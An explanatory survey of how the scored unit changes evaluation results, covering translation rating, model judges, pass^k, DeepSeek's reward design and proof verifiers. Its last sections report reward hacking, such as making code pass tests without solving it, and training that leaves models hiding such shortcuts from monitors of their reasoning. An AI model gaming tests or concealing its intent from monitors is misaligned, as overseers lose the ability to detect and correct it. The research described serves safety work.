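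A text can mislead even if every claim in it is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about Dick Hanley that combines facts about an American football figure and a swimmer with the same name. Wikipedia supports each fact, so the paragraph scores 100%, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the swimmer died in 1970.

Adding context to each claim would expose this error, because "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970" is false. But each added detail can also be wrong, so a longer claim is more likely to mix true and false information, as ChatGPT's sentences did. Added names and dates would not help with the summaries that Zheng, Lapata and Pan rearranged, because the false causes came from the order of the events.

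## Evaluation studies: how results change with the unit that is scored

A translated article can be inconsistent even if each sentence reads well alone. When translation researchers scored the same texts both sentence by sentence and as whole documents, the choice of unit affected whether machines appeared to match human translators.

### Sentences and documents in translation

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did, based on ratings of single sentences. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) compared the same human and machine translations both as single sentences and as whole articles. They asked professional translators which version of each text was better, allowing ties. Each translator judged 55 articles and 120 separate sentences. Four rated adequacy,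 meaning how well the English conveyed the Chinese, and four rated fluency from the English alone. The table shows how often the translators preferred the human version, leaving out ties.

| | Isolated sentences | Whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 86 of 189 (45.5%) | 104 of 178 (58.4%) |
| Fluency | 106 of 172 (61.6%) | 99 of 143 (69.2%) |

When the raters judged adequacy, they had no clear preference between human and machine translations of isolated sentences, but they preferred the human translations of whole documents. In one six-sentence article, the machine translated an app's name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", while the human translator always used the same name. A rater who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice that inconsistency.

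The study was small. Chance would not usually produce a rise of 13 percentage points in adequacy if all the ratings were independent, but they were not, because the four raters judged the same documents. The raters also often disagreed, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.32. The smaller rise in fluency could easily be due to chance.

In many later evaluations, raters see the whole document but still score each segment, which is a sentence or paragraph. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested whether such scores capture the quality of the document. They made incoherent documents by combining segments from different translation systems. Ten professional translators scored English-to-Korean translations, and the average scores out of 100 were 85.6 for isolated segments, 86.1 for segments in coherent documents and 86.9 for segments in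 these mixed documents.

In a separate test, the raters compared matching passages and chose the one that read like the work of a single translator. They picked the coherent passage 87.3% of the time. The scoring form had no place for this judgement because it asked raters to label only segments, even though they were shown a larger unit.

Kim and colleagues treated differences of less than three points as equivalent, although some neighbouring systems in their ranking differed by less than that. But the mixed documents scored slightly higher than the coherent ones, so there was no sign that incoherence lowered the scores. The result covers one language pair and one kind of incoherence.

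### Ranking systems and judging segments

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, tests automatic raters against human ratings at two levels. The system-level test is whether a rater orders pairs of translation systems as people do, and with similar certainty. The segment-level test is whether a rater puts different translations of the same segment in the right order. The table shows some ranks from *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), which compared 45 raters on 14 language pairs. Raters could share a rank.

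| Automatic rater | How it scores a translation | Rank on systems | Rank on segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language model reads the source and translation | 1 | 18 |
| Claude 4 | Language model reads the source and translation | 2 | 31 |
| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model also reads a human translation | 1 | 5 |
| chrF | Counts letter sequences shared with a human translation | 4 | 2 |

GPT-4.1 was among the best at identifying the better translation system but did worse on single segments than chrF, which only compares strings of letters. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by this result and could not fully explain it. Access to a human translation may have helped chrF. On two language pairs that had no human translations, GPT-4.1 ranked second on systems and fourth on segments, but Claude 4 still fell from second on systems to 16th on segments.

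A judge can be right about systems but unreliable about segments. In an invented example, a person and a model judge score four segments from systems A and B.

| Segment | Person: A | Person: B | Judge: A | Judge: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 4 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Average | 75 | 65 | 75 | 65 |

The judge's averages match the person's exactly, but the two agree on the better translation for only two of the four segments, the rate expected by chance. With more segments, even a weak preference is enough to identify the better system. If a judge prefers the better system's translation only 55% of the time, independently for each segment, it has a more than 97% chance of preferring that system's translations on a majority of 400 segments. Averaging can strengthen a relationship in this way, as it did in Robinson's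 correlations across states.

This works only if the judge's errors do not depend on which system wrote the text. If the judge gave every translation by B an extra 15 points, B would average 80 and come first, and scoring more segments would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Lavie and colleagues found signs that automatic metrics overrate translation systems trained with those metrics as rewards. Some systems in their evaluation had this training. When they removed every system that might have had it, the system-level score of COMET-22, a widely used metric, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's score barely changed.

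A rater that ranks systems well may still miss a disastrous translation. Some systems wrote in the wrong language or script, and Lavie and colleagues tested how well each rater detected translations that a person had scored below 10 out of 100. For English to Bhojpuri, a second human rater achieved an F1 of 78%, while GPT-4.1 achieved 39% even at GPT-4.1's best cut-off.

A yes-or-no verdict on a single segment depends on the cut-off as well as the ranking. In 2026, WMT added a task in which systems must decide whether each segment is free of errors. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe two candidate judges that separated good segments from bad ones about equally well. One stayed accurate over a wide range of cut-offs, while the other was slightly better at its best cut-off but got worse faster on either side of it.

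### Trusting one verdict from a model judge

Developers also use model judges to compare chatbots. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The answers came from nine chatbots, which form 36 possible pairs. The table compares the judges with the users, both on pairs of answers and on pairs of chatbots.

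| Judge | Agreement on single votes (kappa) | Chatbot pairs ranked in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 of 36 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku reproduced the users' ranking almost perfectly although they often disagreed with individual votes. Luna's disagreements did not average out. For 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear gap in the votes, Han and Kim tested how many verdicts a judge needed to reproduce the users' preference reliably. Flash-Lite and Haiku needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs. Luna failed on 16 pairs at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. It favoured Anthropic's chatbots much more than the human voters did.

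Judges can be right and still have low agreement with single votes, because each comparison had one vote from one user, who might have chosen an answer that most people would consider worse. The researchers also excluded users' votes for a tie but allowed the judges to declare one, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. In comparisons where none of the three cheaper judges declared a tie, all three disagreed with the user 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. The judges may share a bias, but unusual votes would also make them disagree with the user together.

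Several human labels per item make it easier to separate these explanations. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, studied judges of code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability. They grouped items by how much people agreed about them, then compared each judge with a held-out human rater. The best judges from the original studies scored below this human baseline overall, and three newer models did not consistently improve on them. A single figure for agreement with a pooled human label had hidden the differences between items people agreed on and items they disputed.

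*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on search engines, points out that developers often compare a few strong systems or small variations of one system. A judge may be unable to detect such small differences even if it has a high rank correlation across a wide range of systems.

According to *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), the reliability of individual judgements matters as much as overall agreement when people use a judge to train models or build benchmarks. Random errors can average out over many training updates, but when a developer uses a reward model's scores to discard one answer or choose one by best-of-N, no later score corrects a mistake. Evidence that a reward model ranks systems well is therefore not enough to justify these uses.

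### Success on every attempt

An evaluator must also decide whether success means passing once or passing every time. *τ-bench* (2024), the paper behind the customer-service benchmark, introduced pass^k for this purpose. It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If the agent makes n attempts at each task and c of them succeed, the estimate is the average of

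C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at one task. Its success rate is 75%, but pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. Pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, is 100%, because only two attempts failed.

The formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent and equally likely to succeed. Difficulty can vary between tasks, so we cannot calculate pass^k from an average score. For example, two agents can both average 60%, but one with a 60% chance on every task has a pass^8 of 1.7%, while one that always passes 60% of the tasks and always fails the others has a pass^8 of 60%.

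Real agents fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early result in which GPT-4o passed 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's shop tasks and had a pass^8 of 25%. If the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The agent would serve eight customers correctly 25% of the time, averaged over requests, if they all made the same request, but only about 2% of the time if their eight requests were drawn at random.

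Repeated attempts can also show which failures are due to chance. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash attempted each task three times. In one group of 48 tasks, it succeeded every time on 15 and at least once on 26, so its results varied between attempts on 11 tasks. In another group of 18 tasks, it never succeeded, which suggests a persistent weakness.

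*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) requires consistency across similar questions and repeated attempts. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all the variants in a family correctly on repeated tries, the same five averaged 85.8%.

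Some drop was inevitable, because four independent tries that each have a 97% chance of success will all succeed only 88.5% of the time. The stricter unit also separates models that score almost the same when occasional success is enough. Across 12 representative models, the lenient score ranged from 98.5% to 100%, while the strict score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

These figures do not give the failure rate on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The strict score is also the same for a family with one wrong answer as for a family with none right, so it does not measure how close a model came to full consistency.

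### Matching the unit to the use

Scoring the same outputs in two ways can show that the result depends on the unit scored, but not which result is right. Läubli and colleagues assumed that professional translators were still better than machines, so they took the document ratings to be more accurate. Their data would also fit machines matching people at translating sentences but not at writing consistent articles. A publisher would care about the articles, while a shop translating separate product labels might need only the sentences.

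The choice between pass@k and pass^k also depends on how the system will be used. *τ-bench* recommends pass@k for tasks such as programming, where tests can identify a working solution among several attempts. A customer-service agent usually has no such test for its replies, and each customer needs a correct reply, so pass^k is more informative. Even then, k and the choice of tasks should reflect how people will use the agent, which can't be determined from the benchmark scores.

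## Reports from large training runs at AI developers

Most of the training experiments described so far used small models and short runs, so their results may not hold at the scale of commercial training. Developers' reports cover much larger runs, but they are weaker evidence about label units because companies rarely train a second large model to test a single change, and they choose which failures to publish.

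### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025, later published in *Nature*) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO on maths, programming and logic problems. One reward was for correctness, which a program judged by checking the final answer or running the code against tests. The other, weighted equally, was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

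The run lasted 10,400 training steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. PRM800K, the largest human-labelled dataset discussed above, covers 75,000 solutions, so labelling the reasoning steps of every attempt by hand would have taken about 70 times as much work, even if the attempts were no longer than those solutions. With outcome rewards alone, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to check its work and try other approaches without any reward for doing so.

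DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the project and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, summarises the reasons given in the original report. Small steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge. A learned step scorer also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained as the model changes.

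An excerpt from R1-Zero's reasoning illustrates the first difficulty. The model squares both sides of an equation, rearranges it, writes "Wait, wait", and starts over. An annotator would have to decide whether to count the abandoned algebra. If so, a PRM may discourage the model from trying ideas that might fail, although *ReasoningFlow* found that most errors in such reasoning are never used to reach the answer.

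The reward-hacking objection has independent support, since every run by Cheng and colleagues that relied only on a PRM eventually collapsed. But "inevitably" is too strong, because their best results came from combining step scores with final-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems. The objection also applies to learned scorers in general, whatever unit of text they score. *DeepSeek-R1* rejects outcome-based neural reward models for reasoning tasks. When DeepSeek later trained R1 on general requests, it used learned reward models for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. The objection does not apply to VinePPO, which computes step credit from rollouts instead of a learned scorer, but those rollouts would take a lot of compute for attempts of up to 65,536 tokens.

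Outcome rewards left some faults in R1-Zero's reasoning text, which often mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read as a result. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered accuracy but made the text more readable. The label matched its target because the developers wanted to change the text itself.

DeepSeek also had its two general reward models judge different parts of the response. The helpfulness model judged only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the safety model judged both the summary and the reasoning.

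Some developers still use only outcomes checked by a program. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a variant of GRPO to train two models, one of which reasons at length. Every training problem had an unambiguous automatic check, so the developers did not need a learned reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

### Training a verifier for proofs

Ten months after R1, DeepSeek described a different approach for proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argued that final-answer rewards were not enough because correct answers do not guarantee correct reasoning and many theorems have no final answer to check. Models trained on final answers still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted invalid proofs as correct.

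They therefore trained a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score. Mathematicians provided the first labels by scoring model-written proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

1 − |s′ − s|

This reward also has a granularity mismatch. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because it omits a case. If one verifier identifies the missing case and another reports an algebra error that doesn't exist, both get the full reward as long as they score the proof 0.5. Fan and colleagues' judge had the same weakness.

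Shao and colleagues added a second check called meta-verification. Experts rated the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used these ratings to train a meta-verifier that judges whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. If the meta-verifier rates the invented algebra error 0, the reward falls from 1 to 0.

The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores were as accurate as before. A developer who measured only score accuracy would have missed this improvement. But the meta-verifier produced the ratings, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so the true improvement may be smaller.

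The researchers next used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. At first, when they asked this model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward to

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score) × (rating of self-analysis)

The table shows the reward if the response has the right format and its self-analysis gets the top rating. A lower rating would reduce the second term.

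| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A correct proof always scores higher than a flawed one, and admitting a flaw scores higher than hiding it, so the best strategy is to find and fix flaws before finishing.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labels. Shao and colleagues had it analyse each proof many times and used meta-verification to check any problems it reported. If enough valid analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof got a score of 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

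Repeated checking works well for errors that the verifier sometimes catches. If it detects a flaw one time in ten, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. More analyses don't help with a kind of flaw the verifier never detects, and the model can learn to write proofs with that flaw.

For competition problems, the system kept a pool of candidate proofs and revised them until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then marked the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but its own verifier marked those proofs. This probably favoured the model, which was trained to score well on that verifier, just as translation metrics seem to overrate systems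 trained on them.

The expert marks are good evidence that the whole system could write valid proofs. They do not show how much of its success came from the new label, because DeepSeek also used proof-specific training data, trained the model to assess itself, and ran a lot of computation on each competition problem.

### Why DeepSeek's two reports are compatible

R1 had to reach correct final answers, which a program can check, while DeepSeekMath-V2 had to write valid proofs. AIME grades only final answers, so R1's high scores on it are consistent with the finding that models trained on final answers write bad proofs.

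DeepSeekMath-V2 also scores whole outputs instead of returning to process reward models (PRMs), which score each step. Its verifier looks for errors throughout a proof but gives the proof a single score, so DeepSeek changed what the label measures but not how much text it covers. This avoids having to divide the reasoning into steps, but a correct lemma in a failed proof still gets the proof's low score.

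The reports are harder to reconcile on learned reward models, which R1 avoided for reasoning and DeepSeekMath-V2 depended on. But *DeepSeek-R1* left open what to do when no reliable program can check the result, as with proofs in ordinary language. For these proofs, Shao and colleagues accepted the burden of retraining the verifier, which the R1 team had wanted to avoid, and used meta-verification to make the verifier harder to exploit.

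### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) gives an example of a label that covered the wrong thing. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a form of reward hacking, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

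A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

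Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were openly discussed. At the end there would be 126, about 46 silent and 80 openly discussed. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, and openly discussed ones would have fallen by about 10%. The 61% drop therefore probably reflects less talk about hacking in general, including fewer mentions per hack, and greatly overstates any fall in open hacking.

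The developers wanted to discourage shortcuts, but the penalty also depended on whether the model discussed them. Suppose a shortcut raises the expected reward by 0.5 and the penalty for a detected shortcut is 1. A judge detects 90% of shortcuts that the model discusses and 30% of those it does not. Taking a shortcut and discussing it then changes the expected reward by 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so training discourages it. Taking one without discussing it changes the expected reward by 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, so training encourages it. Averaging over more attempts would not remove this error, because the judge consistently misses more of the shortcuts that the model does not discuss.

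Google ran a partial control, which is unusual in such reports. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that penalizing the reasoning reduced the mentions. It does not show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, since rewards for passing tests can encourage shortcuts even without the penalty. Both results come from small runs, and larger models may respond differently.

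For process supervision, this result makes it important to distinguish text that is the product from text that only describes what the model is doing. A wrong line in a finished proof is a fault in the proof, so penalising that line targets the fault itself. A line such as "I will edit the test file" is evidence of a fault, and the model can omit it and still edit the file. A developer who wants to prevent the edit should penalise changes to the file and leave the reasoning out of the reward. The reasoning then remains useful for monitoring, which is why Google avoids penalising its models' reasoning.

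Even in maths, when a PRM reads the working, a model can avoid a penalty for a bad step by correcting it or by leaving it out. Leaving it out would produce more of the "miracle steps" that Mang and colleagues found, unless the PRM also penalises missing justification. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier does this by marking proofs down for omitted details.

### Similar accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Google's result fits OpenAI's earlier warning that models whose reasoning is strongly supervised can learn to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave. But OpenAI reached a more reassuring conclusion in 2026, after finding that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. Its tests showed no clear loss in how well their reasoning could be monitored, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outside reviewer judged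 in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

Google's and OpenAI's findings can both be right. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts directly, so a model could avoid it by not mentioning them. A grader that sees the reasoning but judges something else may put little pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure would make reasoning less informative, and continues to avoid grading it.

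At Anthropic, the reward function had access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected two earlier models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also describes a separate error that affected less than 0.01% of samples for Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders know about these cases because Anthropic disclosed them, and a company that never looks for such errors will have none to report, so the published incidents cannot show how common the errors are across the industry.

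The rarer error would also be hard to find by inspection. A developer who reads 100 random inputs to the reward function has about a 0.02% chance of missing an error that affects 8% of inputs, but about a 99% chance of missing one that affects 0.01%. Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that works on far more samples. The developer changes the reasoning, keeps the rest of the attempt the same, and checks whether the reward changes. If it does, the label covers the reasoning.

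A reward that passes this test can still influence the reasoning indirectly. One Redwood researcher says that Anthropic's models do not separate their reasoning sharply from their answers and sometimes reason in the answer. He guesses that training on the answers therefore changes how the models reason, and that this training has affected their written reasoning more than the accidents did.
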